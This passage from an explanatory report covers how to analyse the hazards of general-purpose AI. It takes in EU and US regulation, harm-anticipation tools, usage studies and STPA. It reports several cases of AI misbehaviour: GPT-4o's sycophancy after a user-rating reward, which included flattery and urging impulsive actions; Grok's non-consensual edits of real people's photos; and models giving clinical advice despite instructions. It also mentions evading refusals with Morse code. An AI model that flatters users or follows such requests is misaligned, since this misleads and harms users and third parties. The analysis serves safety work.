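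2. **Did the company rule out such uses convincingly?** A sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the same uses. The limits have to be clear, concrete and coherent across all materials. If they are, the chatbot starts out as not high-risk.
3. **Has somebody changed the purpose?** The hospital has. Emergency triage is in Annex III, and ranking patients plainly influences a decision, so the exception for minor tasks is unlikely to apply.
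4. **Who is now responsible?** The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the amended rule. Anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The hospital takes on the provider's duties, and the company stops being the provider of that specific system.
5. **What must the company hand over?** It normally has to supply technical documentation, tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. It owes none of this under Article 25's cooperation rule if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

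The draft's answer to the first question makes a system's capabilities relevant to its intended purpose. The Commission says that high-risk uses will count in particular where the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider may therefore have to test its model to determine its intended purpose. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many providers advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch areas in Annex III. It concludes that such providers may be unable to avoid the high-risk label by excluding high-risk uses in their terms of service.

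Because of the exemption in the last step, a company that carefully forbids triage escapes both the high-risk label and the duty to cooperate, so a hospital that ignores the ban may have to analyse a model it knows very little about. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the supplier of a model inside a high-risk system to agree in writing what information it will provide. This might restore some of the lost cooperation, though a hospital that has broken its supplier's terms is poorly placed to negotiate.

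The rule works better for an organisation that builds a product than for a person who types a question. Boine and Rolnick (2025), as reported by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues in a set of commentaries on AI definitions, describe a teacher who decides to grade students with a language model. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must produce the required documentation. The model's developer could be made responsible instead, but it may not be able to predict every high-risk setting. If it trained a separate model for each setting it could predict, the models would no longer be general-purpose.

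Private use is even harder to classify. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity. If a patient asks a chatbot whether a headache is an emergency, no hospital or other deployer has changed the chatbot's purpose, so the classification depends on how the provider described that purpose.

### What applies in December 2026

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products. The July amendments moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The standards bodies had by then missed two deadlines and published one standard, on quality management.

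The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, accepted comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission must review Annex III's list of high-risk uses every year and can add uses without a new Act. A general-purpose model could change several times between reviews.

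One rule that began to apply on 2 December 2026 depends much less on the provider's intended purpose. It bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this use. It also covers any system for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider therefore cannot avoid the ban just by pointing to the uses described in its manual, because the rule also considers what people could make the system do.

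### When software counts as a medical device in the United States

Under US law, too, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intention from labelling, advertising, statements and the product's design. Under its regulation, a company's knowledge that health professionals use a cleared device in a new way does not by itself show that the company intends that use. The EU's draft guidelines are stricter, because a foreseeable high-risk use counts unless the provider has consistently ruled it out.

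Congress exempted some decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline;
- it supports or makes recommendations to a health professional;
- it lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

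The pharmacist's dose check could meet all four conditions if the chatbot showed the patient's weight, the published limit and the calculation. The last condition is difficult for a language model to meet because, as Relins and Birks warn, the reasons it gives may be fluent but unreliable. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so it does not apply if a patient asks the same question and gets the same answer, even though the product, like the borrowed syringe pump, is unchanged.

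In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. Under the revised guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More clinical functions can therefore be used on wards without FDA review.

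*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested how well models stay within this boundary in practice. The FDA had not authorised any large language model as a decision-support device, so in law none of them performed that function. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 scenarios ranging from preventive care to medical emergencies, with instructions based on the FDA's criteria for staying outside the device rules. Both models still readily gave device-like advice, including specific diagnoses and treatments in emergencies. The FDA's guidance at the time classed such urgent advice as a device function.

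Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The test measured whether the models gave a kind of advice, not whether the advice harmed anyone. But it shows that an inspector who lists a product's functions only from the purposes stated in its documentation can miss one that the product performs on request, in this case giving clinical advice.

### An operational design domain for each application

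Makers of self-driving cars state what a system is for in more detail by writing an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a car's automated functions should work properly. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but unsafe in a city or in snow, so its makers specify conditions such as the kind of road and the weather, and assess the risks within those limits.

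In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) proposes the same for AI in general. Khlaaf argues that without such a domain nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model, because it has too many applications and each brings its own risks. Aviation regulators, similarly, certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore argues that evaluators should assess the risks of each intended use, and considers it unproductive to assume that they must first work out how to test a model on every conceivable task.

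Writing down the permitted use is only the first step in the hazard analysis, because a system can cause harm while doing what its developers or users want. In Khlaaf's example, a car must move into the correct lane before a turn without forcing other drivers to brake sharply.

The proposed domain has five categories. The right-hand column below applies them to a chatbot that a hospital has set up for checking doses.

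| Category | What it covers | Dose checking on a ward |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law or finance | Human health; adult surgical patients |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, from end users to the people whom the data describe and those who label it | Pharmacist as user; patient as subject; nurse who gives the drug |
| Vector | The part of the system where harm can enter or spread, such as data, model or interface | Prescription pasted without the patient's weight |
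| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability, race and pregnancy | Lower safe doses for some older patients |
| Assets | What the organisation must protect, such as data, equipment and staff | Patients' records |

To use the domain, assessors pick an application and a level of detail, such as the product specification or the source code. They ask what hazards could arise from each category and from combinations of categories. They then give each hazard an index that combines its severity with its likelihood, propose measures to reduce it, and recalculate until no undesirable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on data that underrepresents some groups of people, and the classifier may miss a cancer when a doctor uses it on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this hazard as critical and probable.

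The severity classes come from the US military standard, with additions for language models. The critical class, for example, includes manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination that may cause physical or mental harm. Likelihood is a weaker part of the method, since Khlaaf says that estimating it for AI systems is an open problem because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. The military standard avoids this difficulty for software by using control categories instead of likelihood.

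Fixing the domain reduces the number of combinations to assess, but thousands remain. Khlaaf's sample lists include 17 fields of application, 19 protected characteristics, 7 kinds of asset, 8 kinds of user or agent and at least 5 main vectors. Choosing one item from each list gives at least 17 × 19 × 7 × 8 × 5 combinations, or about 90,000. Fixing the application leaves about 5,300. A team could quickly discard most of these as irrelevant to dose checking, but would still have to decide which ones matter. The categories prompt assessors to consider areas they might have skipped, but the assessors must identify the hazards themselves.

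A more serious objection is that users can leave the domain whenever they like. A self-driving car can detect snow and refuse to engage because its sensors observe most of the conditions that define its domain. For a chatbot, many of those conditions are facts about the user. A student, a pharmacist or somebody planning a murder could type "maximum dose of morphine for a 70-kilogram adult", and the model often can't tell which of them did. A hospital can justify assessing only the risk of dose checking by pharmacists if the tool accepts only prescriptions from the hospital's own system. That justification is weak for an open text box, because people can use the installed system for more than the assessment covers.

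### Holding users to the boundary

A company's usage policy resembles the military analyst's list of functions that a system should never perform. It names forbidden uses but does not by itself prevent them, and the company can act only after discovering a breach. The policy does make clear who broke the rules, which is more useful for assigning legal responsibility than for protecting hospital patients.

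Refusals resemble the interlocks that back up a list of permitted uses. A developer can train a model to decline certain requests or add a filter that blocks them. These measures work best when the request itself reveals the danger, as with a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. They work poorly for dose checking, because a model that refused every question about morphine would be useless to pharmacists, while one that answered everyone would allow uses outside the list. People also find ways around refusals, and some users have obtained bomb-making instructions in Morse code. In the test by Weissman and colleagues, instructions alone failed in many cases to stop the models from giving clinical advice, even without such a trick.

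Limits on access change what users can do. A hospital could replace the text box with a form that accepts a drug, a dose and a weight, and returns "within limits" or "ask a doctor". It could also allow only pharmacists to log in and block the model's access to the pumps. Each measure removes uses that a policy could only forbid, and the form also gives engineers a specification to analyse. But the hospital would lose most of the generality for which it bought the model. A developer can limit use more loosely by choosing its customers. When Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen organisations, it reduced the number of possible attackers, but those organisations could still use the model for many purposes.

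The EU's new ban on intimate images suggests how strong a boundary the law may require. The European Parliament and Council list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. A provider's safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them that don't involve significant technical modification, and the provider must correct failures that it observes or that others report. The provider therefore needs evidence of how the system behaves, whereas under the draft guidelines on high-risk uses the main test is whether its documents are consistent.

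The ban can be so specific because it names one kind of output, which a tester can try to produce and a reviewer can recognise. Showing that nobody can use a chatbot for triage would be much harder, because the output may be an ordinary sentence about chest pain. For such uses, a provider can narrow the product or analyse the use as if it were permitted. Analysing the use is often more honest when it is easy to foresee. The Act's other provisions for the most capable models, including a code of practice, are based on the models' risks rather than a list of uses.

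### Tools for imagining uses and harms

All these methods need somebody to think of the system's uses. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) list this among the minimum steps for developers, who should identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, and their effects on individuals, groups and society. They also suggest that each organisation take on the assessments for which it has much better information or ability than others in the chain. A model's developer would then examine weaknesses that affect many applications, and the hospital would examine how the model is used on the ward.

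Researchers have built tools to help people imagine possible harms. *AHA!* ("Anticipating Harms of AI"; Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes one. A user describes a planned application, and the tool combines the people the application might affect with common kinds of AI failure, such as a false alarm. Each combination becomes a short, unfinished story, which crowd workers and a language model complete by describing a harm. For the dose checker, one story might be about the system rejecting a patient's correct prescription.

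The researchers collected 4,113 descriptions of harms for five applications, an average of more than 800 each. The crowd workers and the model together produced a more varied set than either did alone. In interviews, nine professionals who work on responsible AI found affected people and harms in the results that they believed they would have missed. They also said that the tool may replace the problem of thinking up harms with the problem of reviewing them. Somebody has to merge the duplicates, discard the implausible descriptions and rate the rest.

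*Farsight* (2024), by Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a tool that shows developers news reports of related AI incidents as they write a prompt for a new application. The tool also uses a language model to suggest use cases, the people each might affect and the harms that might follow, and developers can edit these suggestions or add their own. Wang and colleagues designed it with the help of 10 people who build AI prototypes and tested it with 42. After using it, participants were better at identifying harms without it. They also found it more useful than existing resources, and their comments suggested that it led them to think more about end users and about harms that were less immediate.

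The two studies support using such tools early, while the design is still easy to change. They measured whether people thought of more harms, or more varied ones, but could not measure how many important harms people missed, because nobody had a complete list. A language model may also be more likely to suggest uses that people have often written about. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking its own pharmacists and nurses what they would try to do with the chatbot, including things the policy forbids. They know that the second check sometimes doesn't happen on a busy night shift, which a developer elsewhere might not think to include.

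## What usage records and incidents show after release

Once a model is in use, its provider can examine conversations to see what people do with it instead of having to guess. Users send millions of messages a day, which is more than staff could read. Many contain medical, personal or business secrets, and some would distress whoever read them. Providers therefore use language models to summarize the conversations for their staff.

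### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic calls its system Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. **Summarise.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done, while leaving out private details.
2. **Cluster.** A program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them with an algorithm called *k*-means, which picks *k* central points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats. In a large sample, *k* can be several thousand.
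3. **Discard small clusters.** The program deletes any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. **Label.** A model reads some of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. **Audit.** A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.
6. **Arrange.** A model groups the clusters under broader headings, and analysts browse the result as a map or a tree.

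Suppose a pharmacist asks Claude whether a morphine dose is safe for a patient. The summary of the conversation might be "check whether a dose of a painkiller is safe", and the conversation might join a cluster called "answer questions about medication doses". An analyst who had never thought of dose checking could find that use there. But the analyst wouldn't know whether the people asking were pharmacists or students unless the summaries included that.

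A Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. To check the results, Anthropic's staff read 200 real conversations, half of which its safety tools had flagged as potentially harmful, and reviewed 183 clusters. They also had Claude write almost 39,000 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics, and tested whether Clio could recover those topics.

| Check | Ordinary conversations | Potentially harmful conversations |
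|---|---|---|
| Summary matches the conversation | 93% | 98% |
| Title fits the cluster | 99% | 96% |
| Clio recovers the topic of an artificial conversation | 94% | 84% |

The test with artificial conversations is the most informative because errors in one step can add to errors in the next. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on harmful topics partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial conversations worse. Each harmful topic had about a thousand conversations, so the test is weak evidence of how well Clio would detect a topic that came up ten times.

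The privacy rules make rare topics even harder to find, because the program deletes clusters below a minimum size. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from systems like Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example of that minimum. In a sample of 100,000 conversations, a use that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about ten times, so its cluster would be deleted. The use would have to occur at least once in 2,000 conversations for the program to keep its cluster.

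When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it drops the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit, and a few authorised employees can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. These employees found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it did not think it could anticipate every risk.

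Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But Clio looks for patterns across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

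### What people use chatbots for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the largest published study of ChatGPT, covers its growth from November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. The researchers used a language model to classify messages from consumer accounts, with up to ten earlier messages as context. OpenAI describes the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

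| Purpose | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% |
| – of which tutoring and teaching | 10.2% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| – of which editing or criticising the user's own text | 10.6% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Technical help | 5.1% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the work-related share of consumer account use kept falling until December 2025.

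OpenAI now updates its usage figures regularly. *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that more than 1 billion people use ChatGPT. The fastest-growing use was making, analysing and finding images and other media, which reached 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image generator in April. For the first quarter of the year, OpenAI (2026) listed health-related documentation among the fastest-growing tasks at work. Safety analysts can use growth figures like these to identify a function that may need attention while it is still a small share of overall use.

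Anthropic's newest usage figures are in the June report of its Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026), which classifies conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, which handles longer tasks, by what Claude produced. The most common products were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Earlier reports each used a seven-day sample, but Anthropic now samples continuously and can see how use changes over time. Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A one-week sample could easily miss or exaggerate that function.

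Anthropic also rates how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, its programming tool, than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork but one human prompt in Claude Code. These figures may be more useful to a hazard analyst than the list of topics, because the military standard's control categories depend on whether someone can intervene. The same function may therefore need a different category in each product.

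### Why common uses are not always significant

Ranking functions by frequency would put writing and tutoring near the top of the list and suicide near the bottom. The expected harm from a function depends on three quantities:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity of the harm

Usage reports measure only how often people use a function. Suppose people use a chatbot for ten million emails, and one in a million embarrasses the sender. They also use it for 1,000 dose checks, and one in a thousand leads to a death. The emails cause ten embarrassments and the dose checks cause one death. Functional hazard analysis classes a function by its worst consequence, so it ranks dose checks above emails even though emails are 10,000 times as common.

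The amount of computation a function uses is also a poor guide to its safety significance. Anthropic found that work conversations generally use more computation when they involve better-paid occupations, but pharmacists are an exception. Conversations matching pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text as those matching the tasks of statistical assistants, who earn roughly a third as much as pharmacists. Checking a dose takes a short question and answer, so it would rank low by this measure too.

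In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often users show signs of serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), 0.15% of the people active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so this small share represents a large number of people:

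800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. If the rate in the first row stayed the same, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million who show signs of suicidal planning or intent.

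The shares are smaller when counted by message instead of by user. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, a seventh of the share of users who showed them. An analyst who saw only the message figures could easily underestimate how many people were involved.

OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly alter the estimates. Suppose 0.07% of users, or 700 in a million, show signs of psychosis or mania, and a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 630 and wrongly flag about 999. More than 60% of its flags would be wrong, and the apparent rate would be 0.16% instead of 0.07%.

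The estimates show that responding to people who may be suicidal is a function ChatGPT performs on a large scale, whatever its makers intended, and a wrong response could contribute to a death. The signs are not diagnoses, and the estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. The conversations may have helped some of these people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI learned that a model could fail at a function its safety tests did not cover. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and it completed the release the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

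The update combined several changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. In one of them, OpenAI added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations also made it worse.

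OpenAI had tested the update in several ways:

- **Standard test sets** measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** concentrated on harm by malicious users and on answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide or health.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model. Some were concerned about its change in tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.
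- **A trial with a small number of users** compared the update with the existing model. The users seemed to like the new one.

None of the tests required before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had therefore identified the failure but had not given anyone the job of checking for it. The military procedure requires that someone have this job for functions that a system should never perform.

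The user trial was also poorly suited to detecting this failure. If people enjoy flattery, they will rate a sycophantic model higher, and a trial based on those ratings will favour it. OpenAI followed the trial's results over the testers' unease when it released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Not all of them used this model on those days, but the figure indicates how many people a fault can reach before a provider notices it.

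OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now asked ChatGPT for advice about intimate personal matters, which had been less common a year earlier. Chatterji and colleagues found that 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, a small share that amounts to nearly 50 million messages a day. This estimate is based on their report that people sent more than 260 million messages a day about learning, about a tenth of the total, which implies roughly 2.5 billion messages a day overall.

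The company promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release. In October, when it published the figures on distress, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's scores on difficult test conversations suggest why it matters which functions have a standard test. They give the share of answers that met the company's own standards:

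| Subject of the test | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Other mental health concerns | 27% | 92% |

The earlier version did best on the subject that OpenAI already covered in its standard tests. This comparison is only suggestive, because the three sets of conversations may not be equally difficult. OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. The clinicians who rated its answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

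Usage records also revealed a weakness that short tests would miss. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could break down in long conversations, and that its filters sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. It then built a test using long conversations based on real situations, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable.

### Grok's image editing

In January 2026, users of the social network X used photo editing, a function that sounds harmless, to show real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. They sent their requests to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which posted many of the edited photographs publicly in reply. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children.

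X first limited image generation through the Grok account on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. By then Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened a formal investigation into X. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January to determine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's functions before adding them to the network in the EU.

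Changing the clothes in a photograph is an ordinary image-editing task that a clothing shop might want for its catalogue. Grok did what its users asked. The harm came from the choice of photograph, the lack of consent and the publication of the result, none of which appears in the description "edit an image". Grok's permission to post publicly was an affordance that made the harm much worse, because the pictures could spread immediately.

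The people harmed were often not the ones using Grok, and users who got the pictures they wanted had no reason to complain, so satisfaction ratings would have been even less useful for detecting the problem than they were with GPT-4o. Outsiders discovered it largely because the pictures were public, and would have seen far less if Grok had delivered them in private chats. The EU's new ban on systems that produce such images without consent covers this function by name.

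### What providers cannot see in their records

Published usage figures omit much of the use that a safety analyst would want to examine. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, excludes business accounts and its programming tool, Codex. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers from their published results. A hospital that bought a dose checker under a business contract would therefore be missing from both. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, receive no records from people who run them on their own computers.

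Usage figures differ a lot between sources. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat, a public collection of conversations gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, compared with 28.8% in OpenAI's global data, while self-expression made up 16.7%, compared with 7.5%. Australians may use chatbots differently, but people who accept free access may also differ from ordinary customers.

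Some researchers ask users to donate their records instead. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, examines 202,590 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Donated conversations let researchers break down categories that companies report only as totals. The donors were all paid online task workers willing to share their history for money, and two thirds were men. People with something to hide are presumably less likely to take part, which is a serious limitation when searching for misuse.

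Anthropic has tried giving outsiders limited access to usage data. According to its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups designed their own studies and analysed the totals independently, but Anthropic collected and controlled the data.

As models do more work as agents, even complete chat records are becoming less informative. Anthropic says transcripts no longer fully capture how people use its models, because many sessions are now long tasks with few human messages. One instruction to "tidy up the ward's records" could lead to hundreds of actions, and a summary of the request might mention none of them.

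Records of conversations also show what people ask for more clearly than what happens next, because they usually end when the conversation does. A provider can see that somebody asked about a morphine dose, but it usually can't see whether a nurse gave the drug or what happened to the patient. Bean and colleagues could measure how much correct advice from the conversation was missing from people's final answers because they ran an experiment and asked for those answers.

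### Incident databases

Incident databases instead collect cases of harm. A nonprofit maintains the AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts reports from anyone. Most reports are news articles, and editors group reports about the same event into a single incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news.

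These collections cover many developers, including those that publish nothing about how people use their models. They can include harm from open-weight models and harm to people who never used the system, such as the women in the edited photographs. They also describe the setting, which usage reports often omit to protect privacy. One well-documented incident is enough to justify adding a function to an analyst's list, even if nobody knows how common the problem is.

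Incident databases depend on somebody noticing the harm, connecting it to AI and reporting it. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a new kind of failure or a shocking picture than a routine mistake. Harm in countries with little press coverage, or in languages that editors and software handle badly, is easier to miss. If a chatbot labels a tenfold overdose as normal and a nurse gives it, the hospital may record a medication error without mentioning the chatbot.

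An entry in an incident database may also rest on an unproven allegation. One family, for example, alleges that ChatGPT guided a teenager to suicide. A database can reasonably list such a case as a warning, but an analyst shouldn't treat it as proof that the system caused the harm.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these incident collections, because they do not record how often people used a system without harm. If reports double in a year, the technology may have become more dangerous, twice as many people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested. Hospitals could fill part of this gap by asking in their own error reports whether anyone had consulted a chatbot. They would then learn of some dose-checking failures that neither the chatbot's provider nor a newspaper would ever see.

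## Hazard analysis that starts from the harm

Hazard-driven analysis starts with a possible harm and works back to the system that could contribute to it, much as an incident report does after a harm has occurred. Analysts therefore don't need a list of the system's functions to begin.

The best-known method of this kind is STPA. Nancy Leveson proposed the accident model behind it in the early 2000s and later developed the method with John Thomas. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* that STPA targets accidents in which every part works as designed, which they consider the most common kind in complex systems that rely on software. Engineers have used STPA in spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation.

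### One command from a heating agent

Suppose a care home puts an AI agent running on a general-purpose model in charge of its heating and ventilation. The manager types instructions such as "keep the bills down this winter", and the agent reads sensors and sends commands to the boiler, the fans and the dampers (flaps that let in fresh air). *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps for analysing such a system.

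The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. A loss occurs when something people value is disregarded or violated, so the list can include more than injury. In the care home, a resident might fall ill, the building might be damaged, or the agent's motion sensors might reveal when residents leave their rooms.

The analysts then name the hazards that could lead to those losses, describing each as something the home can control. The home can't prevent a fire in a nearby field, but it can control whether the ventilation draws in the smoke, so one hazard is "the air in occupied rooms contains dangerous smoke or fumes". Others are rooms too cold for frail residents and frozen water pipes.

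In the second step, the analysts draw who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back:

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | The model inside the agent | Release or withdraw a version | Fault reports |
| Manager | The agent | Give instructions, set limits, switch it off | Daily summary, complaints |
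| Agent | Boiler, fans and dampers | Set temperature, set fan speed, open or close dampers | Temperature, carbon dioxide, damper position |
| Caretaker | The same equipment | Override the agent at a wall panel | What the caretaker notices in the building |

In the third step, they take each control action and look for situations in which it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. For the command "close the fresh-air dampers", they might write:

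| How the command becomes unsafe | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Smoke drifts over from a field fire and the agent leaves the dampers open | Smoke enters the rooms |
| Given wrongly | The agent closes the dampers to save heat while decorators are using solvent-based paint | Fumes build up |
| Mistimed | The agent closes the dampers after smoke has filled the corridors | Smoke stays inside |
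| Wrong duration | The agent reopens the dampers before the smoke has cleared outside | Smoke enters after all |

These headings resemble the four ways a function can go wrong in functional hazard analysis, but an unsafe control action need not be a failure. When the agent shuts the dampers on the decorators, it is saving money as instructed, and the dampers work properly. No simple rule would cover all four rows, because closing the dampers is dangerous in one situation and necessary in another. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of turning off a building's electricity, which is safe only during scheduled maintenance.

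Finally, the analysts look for causes. They might find several for the paint fumes:

- **Missing feedback.** The sensors measure temperature and carbon dioxide, but not solvents.
- **Wrong information.** The booking calendar shows the corridor as empty, and the agent relies on the calendar.
- **Poor coordination.** The caretaker knows about the decorators, but the manager who told the agent to save money does not.
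- **A changed model.** The developer has released a new version that pursues savings more aggressively than the one the home tested.

The analysts turn these causes into requirements. The home could make decorators lock the dampers open at the wall panel before they start work. It could also fit a timer that reopens the dampers after 20 minutes unless staff keep them shut. But during a field fire, when staff may be busy moving residents, the timer could let in the smoke. The timer is a new controller, so the analysts have to add it to the diagram and repeat the third step.

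### Listing what a model can act on

This analysis did not require anyone to know everything the agent's model can do. The model may be able to translate Portuguese or explain drug doses, but it can change the air in the building only through a few commands, which an installer can list from the agent's permissions. The hazard-driven approach is attractive for general-purpose AI mainly because analysts can list a system's affordances, such as these commands, instead of its model's capabilities, which nobody can list.

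The list also grows slowly. For an agent with six commands, the analysts examine 24 combinations in the third step, because each command can become unsafe in four ways. A seventh command, to unlock the front door, would add four more. Replacing the model with a more capable one would add none, though the analysts should recheck their answers because the new model may use the same commands differently.

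A short list of commands does not make the analysis finite, since each command can become unsafe in any number of situations, and someone still has to think of those situations.

Some affordances are also too broad for an analyst to learn much from them. "Send a message to staff" is one entry, but the message could contain anything, including bad medical advice. A web browser or a command line is equally broad. A chatbot's only affordance may be its replies, which it can use to check a dose, help a student revise or write a fraudulent email. Listing affordances is therefore most useful where each one permits only a narrow range of effects, as a damper does.

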